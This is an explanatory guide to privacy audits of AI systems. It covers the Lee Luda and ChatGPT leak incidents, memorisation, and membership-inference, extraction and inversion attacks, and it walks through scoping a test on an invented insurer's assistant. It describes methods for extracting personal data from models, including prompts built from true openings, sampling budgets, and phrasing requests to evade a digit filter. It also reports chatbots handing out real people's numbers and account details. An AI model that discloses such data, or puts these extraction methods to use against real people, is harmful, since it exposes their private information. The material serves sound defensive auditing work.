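# Auditing AI systems for leakage of personal data

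## What leaks from an AI system, and what a privacy audit tests

A privacy audit tests whether someone can obtain personal data from an AI system. The auditor attacks the system under controlled conditions and measures what comes out. Companies build AI systems from large collections of text, images and records about people, and parts of those collections can reappear in the systems' output.

In early 2021, Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, began to include the names, addresses and bank account numbers of real people in its answers, as Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. These people had given excerpts of their private chats on the messaging service KakaoTalk to a dating advice app owned by the chatbot's developer, Scatter Lab. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won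 that April. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the commission found that Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users, and had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company had also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, from which the chatbot picked its replies. A bank account number in an answer may therefore have come from an old message that the chatbot repeated in full. A class action over the same chats led to a judgment in a Seoul court in June 2025, which is under appeal according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

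The commission also objected to the app's terms. Scatter Lab had relied on a line about "New Service Development", and the commission held that users could not have foreseen from it that their messages would be used for a chatbot. A reviewer could reach that finding by reading the terms, without using Lee Luda. This kind of paper review relies on contracts, data inventories and impact assessments. It doesn't establish whether a stranger could get a bank account number out of the chatbot, how often or with how much effort, so a privacy auditor tests this by trying to do it. A chatbot that leaks nothing under test may still be built on data that the company had no right to use. In slides for a webinar on whether a model is free of personal data, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, listed documentation separately from audits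 and from tests of resistance to attack.

### Personal data, the model and the system

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to a living person who has been or could be identified. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) interpreted this definition broadly for AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It said that information can relate to a person even when it exists only in a form no human could read, and that information from a model can be personal data even if it is inaccurate.

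A leak can be harmful even when it is inaccurate. In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from strangers looking for an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. In the cases he could trace, mostly Google's Gemini, and once ChatGPT, had wrongly given his real number as the business's own.

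An auditor also has to know whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system. The model is the set of trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output for a given input. The system is the model plus what the operator has built around it, such as an interface, filters, tools, a searchable store of documents and a memory of past conversations. Under the EU AI Act, too, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to count as a system.

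Some leaks have nothing to do with the model. For about nine hours in March 2023, other users could see some ChatGPT Plus subscribers' names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *User Personal Information Leak*. The fault was in the service, so testing the model's parameters would not have found it. Conversely, a system can pass a test that its model alone would fail, for example when a filter blocks phone numbers that the model reproduces.

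### Memorisation and loss

Developers want a model to generalise, meaning to learn patterns that hold for new cases. A model memorises when it also retains specific training records. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, illustrates the difference with faces in *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026): a model that generalises has the structure of a human face, while one that memorises has the exact face of individual no. 4589. CNIL says memorisation happens when a model is too complex for its data or is trained too long on a limited set.

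Much of what a language model retains raises no privacy concern. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the start of a San Francisco address, and it completed the line with a correct postcode. To separate such cases from worrying ones, they counted how many training documents contain a string. They call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if some prompt makes the model output it and at most *k* training documents contain it. A phone number found on a single web page has *k* = 1, even if the page repeats it ten times. The smaller *k* is, the less plausible it is that the output is common knowledge.

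To detect memorisation, auditors lean on the model's own probabilities. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it assigns a probability to each possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which is the same as adding up the negative logarithms of the single probabilities:

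$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the tokens, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives a token based on the tokens before it. Suppose a phone number splits into five tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.59 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 0.5. If it gives each a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.00001 and the loss is about 11.5.

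Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts in many small steps. Each step that uses a given record lowers the loss on that record directly, while a comparable record outside the training data benefits only from the patterns the two share. Phone numbers share almost nothing beyond the dialling code, so other people's numbers don't help to predict the rest of a given number. A very low loss on a full number is therefore hard to explain unless that number was in the training data.

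Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, show the same gap in their confidence. If a diagnostic model returns "ill" with a probability of 99.8% for one man's file, the file may have been in its training data. It may also just be an easy case, which any decent classifier would be confident about, just as any language model gives a stock phrase a low loss. Many tests therefore need a reference model (or shadow model), which the auditor trains with or without the record in question to show how a model normally behaves.

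This kind of leakage is less closely tied to overfitting than researchers long assumed. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. GPT-2's loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on other text, yet Carlini and colleagues still found individual documents that it had memorised. The average gap across millions of documents can be small even when the model has memorised a few people's details.

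### Where the data come from

Personal data can leave an AI system from four places, and Lee Luda had at least two of them.

Personal data can leak from a model's parameters. These are numbers that encode statistical relationships in the training data, so nobody can read a name in them directly. But the right input can make the model output personal data that the EDPB describes as "absorbed" in the parameters. Carlini and colleagues obtained one person's full name, email address, phone and fax numbers and physical address from GPT-2. The details were already public as contact information for a software project, but the researchers argued that this was still a privacy leak because the model reproduced them outside the purpose for which the person had shared them. Such leaks can also happen without an attacker. The same team found memorised text among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published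 from GPT-3. Reproducing memorised text in ordinary outputs is usually called regurgitation.

A second source of leaks is the retrieval store, meaning the documents, databases or web pages that a system searches before it answers. Lee Luda's database of 100 million messages was one, and the open web can serve the same purpose. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for his own number and getting one he had used for many years, then an old address. Both appeared to come from a PDF of a freedom of information request he had made in 2016. An operator can stop such a leak by removing the document or blocking the source, but neither step affects a number stored in the model's parameters.

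Conversations with an AI system can also leak. People type and upload a great deal about themselves, operators keep the transcripts, and some systems carry notes about a user from one session to the next. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody confirmed any malicious access. If an operator trains a model on such logs, their contents can end up in its parameters too.

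The fourth source is inference, which involves no stored record. Someone who asks a chatbot about night shifts at a particular hospital, and later about insulin doses, has stated neither a job nor a diagnosis, but a model can make a good guess at both. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) explained why developers can't simply prevent this. If a model shows that certain visible traits go with a genetic risk, anyone can draw conclusions about a person with those traits, even if that person's data wasn't used in training. A model that allowed no such conclusions would be useless. They therefore measured only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. That limit is sensible for a study of training data but too narrow for a full audit, because a deduction about an identifiable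 person is still information relating to that person.

These sources can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Fernando's number might have come from a training document or a web page the system looked up, or the model might have generated the digits by chance. Each case would need a different remedy.

### The attacks

Extraction means obtaining training data from a model, typically word for word. For example, a user might type the opening of a patient letter, and the model might complete it with the real patient's name and diagnosis.

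Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, but its membership can itself be private information. In an example from Shokri and colleagues, someone who discovers that a patient's clinical record was used to train a model for a certain disease learns that the patient has the disease. Auditors call records in the training data members and comparable records outside it non-members.

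In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model and known facts about a person to deduce an unknown one. In CNIL's example, the attacker knows someone's age, sex and postcode, tries different incomes in the input, and keeps the one that gets the most confident response. CNIL distinguishes this from a statistical guess, such as that people in a certain district tend to be rich. In practice, an auditor can only tell the two apart by running the attack on people whose data was used in training and on people whose data was not. If the attack recovers incomes equally well for both groups, the model has revealed a pattern in the population, and there is no sign that it leaked anyone's record.

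Reconstruction means rebuilding a training record, or an approximation of it, from a model. One form is model inversion, which CNIL illustrates with a face classifier. The attacker starts with an image of random grey pixels, and the model gives a 0.01% probability that it shows a certain Mr Dupont. The attacker then reads the gradient from the model or estimates it. The gradient is a set of numbers indicating which pixels to lighten or darken to raise that probability. A slight change raises it to 0.05%, and after many rounds the noise has become a blurred but recognisable face. Shokri and colleagues point out that inversion produces only features typical of a class, not an actual member of the training data. The result still looks like a real person when each class is one person, but a class such as "smiling" probably produces a face that belongs to nobody.

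### Access and error rates

A black-box test uses only what the interface returns. A white-box test uses the model's parameters and internal values, such as gradients and activations (the intermediate results the model computes on the way to an output). Black-box access varies widely. Carlini and colleagues assumed an interface that would give them the probability of any text they chose, while many chat products return only text. Two black-box audits may therefore have very different chances of finding a leak.

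Membership tests make two kinds of error, so they need two figures. The true-positive rate is the share of members that a test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Imagine two tests, each run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | All verdicts correct |
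|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 100 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 55% |
| Test B | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Test B is right more often overall, but a flag from it is only weak evidence that a record is a member. Test A misses most members, but the records it flags are almost always members, which is a much more serious privacy breach for those 100 people. Shokri and colleagues reported precision (the share of flagged records that really are members) and recall (the true-positive rate). Precision depends on the ratio of members to non-members. With 100 non-members for every member, test A's precision drops from 99% to 50%, and test B's from 60% to about 1.5%.

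### A short history

These attacks predate chatbots. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used the confidence values that models return with their predictions to recover recognisable faces and to estimate whether people in a lifestyle survey had admitted to cheating on a partner. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) traces both attribute inference and reconstruction to Fredrikson's work, and "model inversion" can mean either in older papers. Shokri and colleagues followed with membership inference, which they tested on models from Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. Their method required a set of reference models and another model to interpret the results, but *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed that a simple threshold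 came close to its accuracy. Carlini and colleagues moved the field to language models by extracting training data from GPT-2, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported extracting memorised data from ChatGPT. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) examines whether attacks that recover personal data carry over between languages. Despite this research, auditors have had limited tools. CNIL describes the literature as scattered and the published code as mostly experimental, with no common standard for the tests. In June 2025 it began PANAME, an 18-month project with other French public bodies to build a shared software library for these tests.

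## Setting the scope: whose data, which attacker, how much access

Before running any of these attacks, an auditor has to decide whose data the audit covers, who might try to obtain that data, how much of the system that person can reach, and which results count as a leak. Security specialists call the description of the attacker a threat model. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB told regulators to look for a threat model in a company's documentation when the company claims its model is anonymous.

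### Why the scope comes first

An auditor who defines a leak only after seeing the output can reach almost any verdict. Suppose a model gives a woman's full name and the right street but the wrong house number. The developer may call this a coincidence and a critic may call it a leak, and nobody can settle the disagreement without a rule agreed beforehand.

Running many tests creates a similar problem. Suppose an auditor runs 20 different membership tests on a record that was not in the training data, and each test has a false-positive rate of 1%. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least one of them flags the record is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An auditor who reports only the test that flagged the record makes it look like training data. A developer can mislead in the opposite direction by reporting only the tests that did not flag a record.

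Some choices also have to be made before training starts. A good membership test needs comparable records that the developer kept out of training, and planted records, which are artificial ones used to measure how much a model retains, have to be added to the training data. If the model already exists, the auditor must use weaker comparisons.

An auditor can still follow up a surprising result. The report should label any such finding as unplanned, and the auditor should try to repeat it with new prompts.

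### People and types of data

A customer's letter often names relatives, doctors and the employee who answered it, so an audit that covers only customers leaves people out. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant for every person in the training data, which an average can't show. Random sampling can also miss people. If 50 records out of 200,000 are highly unusual, a random sample of 1,000 will contain 0.25 of them on average, so the auditor has to pick some rare records on purpose.

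The auditor should also list the types of data separately. In a checklist for developers, CNIL (2025) asks for the likelihood of extraction for each type in as much detail as possible, and a leaked postcode calls for a different response from a leaked diagnosis. The auditor also needs a rule for data that are already public. Carlini and colleagues counted the contact details they obtained from GPT-2 as a leak even though the details were public. One workable rule is to count such cases but report them separately.

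Some attacks reveal facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a certain illness. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls these property inference attacks. A company may want to keep such a figure secret, but the figure usually doesn't relate to an identifiable person, so a privacy audit can normally leave these attacks out.

CNIL's application form for companies that wanted to try PANAME is a useful template for setting the scope of an audit. CNIL asked for the format and volume of the data, the categories of personal data, the legal basis for the training, the model's size and purpose, its intended users, the planned attacks, and the computers and working days available. It also asked whether the applicant could supply reference models. CNIL and its partners released the first version of the software on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reported in *C'est quoi PANAME,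 ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*.

### Attackers and what they know

Most audits should consider at least four attackers: a customer, an employee, an outsider without permission to use the system, and someone who holds leaked weights. The EDPB expects companies to consider ordinary users, unintended third parties and direct access to the model. It accepts that a model only employees can reach may need different tests from a public one. But restricting access doesn't by itself make a model anonymous, and CNIL adds that contracts forbidding misuse can't replace technical protection.

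The EDPB also lists the cost and time an attacker would need, and the technology available now and in the near future. An auditor can turn the cost into a budget of questions. If a service allows 200 questions a day and the auditor assumes an attacker with one account and three months, the budget is about 18,000 questions.

What an attacker already knows matters as much as their access to the model. A man who knows his former wife's full name, her hospital and the date of her operation can prompt the model with the opening of a discharge letter that a stranger couldn't write. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) separates an attacker who can only send prompts from one who also knows how the developer fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset), how many records it used, and what similar records look like. A former employee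 could easily know all of this. An attacker may also know the defences. If a filter blocks phone numbers written in digits, an attacker who knows this can ask for the number in words.

Auditors disagree about how strong the imagined attacker should be. NIST defends tests that assume full knowledge of the system because they show how it holds up in the worst case. These tests also save time, since an auditor with two weeks can use the weights to find what an outsider might find in a year. The GDPR's test, however, is based on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and a leak that appears only with the weights and half of the training file may be poor evidence of what an attacker could extract through a chat window. An auditor can test each attacker with the access that attacker would have, add one stronger test as an upper bound, and report the results separately.

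### Levels of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) added "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, source code, training data and similar material. It also described an arrangement in which the auditor can run any computation on a model but cannot copy its parameters. This gives the auditor nearly everything that a copy would and lowers the developer's risk of theft.

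Authors use these terms differently, though. Grey-box access in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* is knowledge about the fine-tuning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it means logs, hidden instructions, retrieval stores and records of tool use, without the weights, which is typically what a company has when it deploys someone else's model. An audit plan should therefore list what the auditor can actually do:

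| Access to the model | Tests it allows | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts that try to extract records; attacks on retrieval and tools; membership tests that estimate probabilities from the text | Anyone with an account, including outside auditors and regulators |
| Token probabilities | The same, plus membership tests based on the loss | Customers of some programming interfaces; whoever runs the model |
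| Fine-tuning interface | The same as text only, plus attempts to train the model into giving out records | Customers of some hosted services |
| Weights | Loss on any text, gradients, activations and model inversion, with no filters or query limits | Anyone, if the developer has published them; otherwise the developer, or a thief |
| Weights, training data and code | All of these, plus checks of outputs against the training data, matching reference models and planted records | The developer, and auditors it admits |

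Outside auditors rarely get access to much more than a system's text output. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), leading companies decide how much access to give to their systems, and evaluators rarely, if ever, see the training data.

Text-only access can be enough for a membership test. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimated word probabilities from text alone on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. On average they flagged 42% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is high enough that a single flag is weak evidence.

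For a fine-tuned model, access to the original model (the base model) is especially valuable. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes an auditor who can get token probabilities from both models to find what fine-tuning changed. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the two models at the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Even there, the fine-tuned model tends to give the correct token a higher probability than the base model does if the text was in the fine-tuning data. The method detected 14.0% of the fine-tuning texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, against 1.8% for earlier methods, without training a reference model. According to *JUMP* (2026), the base model is available when a developer discloses which published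 model it started from, or when the developer audits its own model and has kept both versions.

### Signs that a model needs testing

Not every model needs an attack test, but CNIL expects every developer that trains on personal data to analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that this analysis should include attacks:

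- The training data identify people precisely, for example through names, faces, voices or exact dates of birth.
- They include rare records, which a model tends to memorise first.
- They contain exact or approximate duplicates.
- The model has many parameters for the amount of training data.
- The model overfits.
- The training method gives no formal guarantee, such as differential privacy, which limits mathematically how much any one record can change the model.
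- The developer fine-tuned the model on personal data.

CNIL's factors also include whether a model generates content similar to its training data and whether attacks on comparable models have been published. CNIL sets no threshold for the number of parameters, because the threshold would depend on the model's function and the volume of data.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for two of these signs. The study measured how often an attack extracted records that appeared once, 10 times or 50 times in the fine-tuning data. For the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 69% and then 94%. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate was already 7% for records that appeared once, so removing duplicates would have reduced the leakage without ending it. With differential privacy, the measured rate was zero for both models at every repetition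 level, although another attack might still succeed.

A single sign that a model may leak personal data can be enough reason to test it. CNIL describes a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' addresses, medical histories and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, and an attacker might use the model's scores to find out whether one of those patients has cancer. CNIL considers these rare records enough to justify a test. In another example, a neural network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few homes in the data own a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which would reveal that they were in the data.

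According to CNIL, the absence of warning signs does not prove that a model is anonymous. Failing to extract training data with a few quick prompts does not prove it either. The rule is stricter for a system built around a model that is not anonymous. If the provider claims that filters and access limits take the system's use outside the GDPR, CNIL requires attack tests in all cases.

### Starting with the easiest attack

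CNIL recommends running attacks in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest. Once an attack extracts personal data, the auditor identifies the type of data. The auditor can then stop and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or continue with harder attacks to find how likely each type is to be extracted.

CNIL illustrates this with a hospital that builds a language model to help write consultation reports. The hospital first trains the model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports with patients' identities replaced by pseudonyms. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the medical reports. If the hospital stops testing there, it must treat the medical data as easy to extract too. Further testing may show that the medical data are harder to extract. This matters because the necessary safeguards depend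 on which data are at risk.

An auditor can stop early only after an attack has succeeded. Stopping then saves work and errs on the side of caution, but it doesn't show the hospital which medical reports are exposed. If easy attacks fail, the auditor has to try every other attack that someone is reasonably likely to use because, as CNIL notes, resistance to one technique doesn't imply resistance to another. The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's access. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is easy for someone who has both sets of weights but impossible for most customers.

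### The audit as a use of personal data

A successful extraction test reveals real people's data to the auditor. CNIL warned companies testing PANAME that attacking a model may itself count as processing personal data under the GDPR. Each company was to act as the controller of its own tests, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for it. It had to use lawfully obtained models and data, document its legal basis, work in a secure environment, admit only authorised staff, log every operation, and base no decisions about individuals on the results.

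CNIL treated those tests as scientific research, which made it easier to reuse data that companies had collected for another purpose. Its reasons included the shared method, the public bodies in charge and the plan to publish the lessons. A private audit for one company may have none of these features. The company could rely on its legitimate interest in finding leaks, but the EDPB requires that the processing be necessary for that interest and that people's rights not outweigh it. Processing health data or other sensitive categories also requires an exception under the GDPR. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under this stricter rule if the items cannot be separated when they are collected.

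The plan should also say how auditors will handle the data they extract. They can often log the type of data and the number of the matching training record, then delete the text once a second person has confirmed the match. They shouldn't check extracted records by pasting them into an outside chatbot or phoning the people concerned. Someone must have the authority to act on a serious finding. CNIL tells providers to block the weakness, check whether anyone has already exploited it, and consider whether a data breach has occurred. If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the provider has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

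Testing another company's service requires that company's permission. An attack without it can break the terms of use and, in many countries, criminal law on unauthorised access to computers. A written agreement should specify the accounts, dates and number of queries, and a person to call if other customers' data appear. A company auditing its own product may also need its cloud provider's consent.

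### An invented case: an insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer downloads a language model whose weights are public, fine-tunes it on 200,000 claim letters, and offers it as a chat assistant to claimants and its own claims handlers. The assistant searches the database of live claims before answering. It returns only text, and the fine-tuned weights stay on the insurer's servers. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning open models on medical, legal or business records as common practice among organisations.

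The letters name claimants, other drivers, witnesses, doctors and handlers. They contain policy numbers, bank details and diagnoses, so nearly every sign on CNIL's list is present. Replies that quote earlier letters repeat the same details many times. At an assumed 400 tokens per letter, the fine-tuning data total 80 million tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters has 100 parameters per token. The ratio would be much lower if the insurer trained only a small set of added parameters, as many developers do. The insurer did not use differential privacy, and it decides to test the model.

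| Attacker | Access | Side knowledge | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Text, with retrieval | Own letters; the other driver's name | Any detail of a claim that the account may not see |
| Claims handler | Text, with retrieval over assigned claims | Claim numbers and letter templates | Any detail of a claim assigned only to colleagues |
| Outsider with a stolen login | Text, with retrieval | Public information | Any detail of a claim other than the account holder's |
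| Holder of leaked weights | Weights, without retrieval | The base model; one genuine letter as a pattern | A name together with the right policy number, bank account or diagnosis from a training letter, if the base model doesn't produce it |

If the outsider sees the account holder's own claim, that is a password security problem, so the insurer leaves it to another team. The audit also excludes the base model's public training text, because the insurer has no copy. This exclusion doesn't reduce the insurer's duties, because CNIL expects everyone who uses a model that is not anonymous to meet their GDPR obligations. The insurer therefore asks the original developer for its test results.

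The base model must be the exact version the insurer started from. Developers often modify public models and republish them, so a comparison with the wrong ancestor would mix the effects of their changes with those of the claim letters. CNIL's *AI* (2026) presents Genmod, a tool for exploring how such models descend from one another.

The insurer should keep all the letters of, say, 2,000 claimants out of training. If it held back single letters instead, the model would still learn those claimants' names and policy numbers from their other letters, and the comparison between held-out and training letters would fail. If it has already trained the model, it can use letters that arrived afterwards, but these may mention a recent storm or new repair prices, so a test might detect a letter's date instead of its membership. The insurer runs membership tests because the letters they flag are good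 candidates for extraction, even though someone who already holds a claim letter learns little from discovering that it was in the training data.

For the retrieval tests, the auditor fills a copy of the claims database with invented claimants, so that a successful attack exposes no real person. The auditor then asks the assistant simple questions from a claimant's account, first with retrieval on and then with it off, and attacks the weights last. If the assistant reveals another person's claim only with retrieval on, the insurer can tighten the database permissions, but it still has to test whether the model itself leaks any of the 200,000 letters.

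## Testing through the interface whether training data can be extracted

The insurer's auditor has the claim letters, so an extraction test can start from known records. The auditor first turns off retrieval, memory and tools, so that the output comes only from the model.

### The procedure

1. **Sample the records.** The auditor draws training letters at random, adds some rare and some heavily repeated ones on purpose, and marks the detail to recover in each, such as a bank account number. Letters from the 2,000 held-out claimants serve as controls.
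2. **Write the prompts.** One prompt is the true opening of the letter, up to the word before the marked detail. Another is a question that names the person, such as "What is Anna Berg's policy number?"
3. **Draw many outputs for each prompt at fixed settings.** The model version, the length limit and the temperature (which sets how much chance goes into the choice of each token) stay the same throughout. Every attempt starts a new conversation.
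4. **Match the outputs against the source.** A script looks for the marked detail, using a rule that the auditor wrote down beforehand.
5. **Compare with the controls.** The auditor runs the same prompts, settings and rule on the held-out letters, and runs the training letters through the base model as well.

Software can find personal details, but someone has to check what it finds. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, note that a detector can mistake the programming constant 2147483647 for a phone number, because 214 is the area code of Dallas. They checked detections by hand and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

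### Choosing the prompts

The best prompt for extracting a record is usually its true opening, because the model was trained on the same words in the same order. Subramani and colleagues gave several models up to 80 tokens of the text before each personal detail. Pythia-6.9B, an open research model trained on the Pile, completed 13.6% of the 483 details exactly, including 19.6% of email addresses but only 3.3% of phone numbers without a country code. Even the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7% of the details.

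Prompting with true openings misses some training data that other prompts can extract, so these rates may not be an upper limit on real leaks, even though few attackers have the opening of a stranger's letter. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* compared true openings with short random snippets of web text as prompts for GPT-Neo 6B, another open model. The model completed 5,010 sequences from their true openings. The random prompts, which produced several hundred billion tokens of output, extracted only about 35% of these, but they also extracted 618 sequences that the true openings had missed. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of prompt if the budget allows.

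The prompt also depends on what the attacker knows. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) tests three cases. An attacker who knows nothing about the records lets the model write freely and collects the names and addresses that appear. An attacker who has a sentence with a name blanked out tries to fill in the blank, which the paper calls reconstruction, in a narrower sense than usual. The third attacker also has a list of possible names and only needs to pick the right one, which proved much easier. For the insurer, that attacker could be a claims handler who knows which four people were in a car and wants to know which of them was drunk.

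An auditor can combine several known facts about a named person in one prompt. *ProPILE*, a 2023 study, built its prompts from details such as a name and a phone number and asked for a missing one. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProPILE showed that careful wording and automatically tuned prompts can make a model disclose significantly more. A single phrasing is therefore a weak test. The auditor should also write prompts in every language that the records use, since *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction rates differed clearly between seven languages, even for models trained on the same data.

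*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that prompting with true openings works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it. In the ChatGPT study, researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had already obtained from ChatGPT's chat model and prompted the same model with their openings. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a related OpenAI model without the conversational format completed 75%. Safety training can hide memorised data without removing it, so if the insurer's assistant refuses to continue a letter, the auditor should repeat the test on a version of the fine-tuned model from before any chat or safety training, provided the insurer kept one.

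### How many outputs to draw

Suppose the model includes a claimant's bank account number in 0.1% of its outputs to a certain prompt. One output misses the number with probability 0.999. If the outputs are independent, 1,000 of them all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number therefore appears at least once with probability 63%. In general, a detail that appears in a share $p$ of outputs will appear at least once in $n$ tries with probability

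$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share of outputs with the detail | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If 0.1% of outputs contain the detail, the auditor needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. An attacker who asks the 18,000 questions from the earlier example through one account would almost certainly get it. Finding nothing in 100 outputs would be consistent with this leak, so the auditor needs a confidence bound to determine how common a leak the test has ruled out.

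Many studies draw a single output per record using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed how this can miss a memorised passage. In one of their examples, the model's first choice was right for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding left the passage there and did not return to it. With random sampling, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would get it after about six attempts on average.

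Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no verdict with two numbers, $n$ and $p$. They count a record as extractable if the probability that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is at least $p$. They tested this on 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the 50-token passages from Pythia 2.8B. With sampling and an unlimited number of attempts, the rate rose to 9.04%.

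The greedy test can overestimate what a user with only a few attempts would extract. Hayes and colleagues found that the share of emails with an even chance of appearing matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but with repeated sampling GPT-Neo leaked more.

Testing whether a sequence could be extracted with unlimited attempts does not measure practical risk either. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calculated that a sequence with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract with 95% certainty. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They propose calling a sequence extractable only if it also appears within a realistic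 number of attempts, and used 100,000 as an illustration.

An auditor with the model's weights can calculate the probability of a sequence exactly, but one with a text-only interface has to estimate it by counting how often the sequence appears in the outputs. For example, 12 hits in 1,000 outputs give an estimate of 1.2%. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software toolkit for privacy audits, supports both the single-output test and the probabilistic one.

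Sampling 1,000 outputs for every letter gets expensive, so the auditor can first draw 100 for each and then concentrate on the letters that had hits. The rates for those letters have to be estimated from the new outputs alone, because some of the first hits may have been due to chance and counting them again would inflate the rates. Repeated sampling is useless if the service reuses stored answers or the temperature is zero, since the auditor may then collect the same text 1,000 times.

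A rare correct answer is less harmful if the attacker can't tell it from hundreds of wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues argue that attackers often can, because they can check a phone number or credit card number by other means. The auditor should still record how often each wrong answer appeared. If the true account number appears in 1% of outputs and no other number appears in more than 0.1%, the attacker can identify it by frequency alone.

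### Deciding what counts as a match

A long exact match is strong evidence that a passage came from the training data. The ChatGPT study counted a passage as training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a known text. The researchers chose that length by checking news articles written after the training data had been collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

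This rule can't work for a phone number or a date of birth, which is only a few tokens long. For short details, the auditor should count a match only if the model gives the right value for the right person. A real account number next to the wrong name may still be a leak, but the auditor should count it separately.

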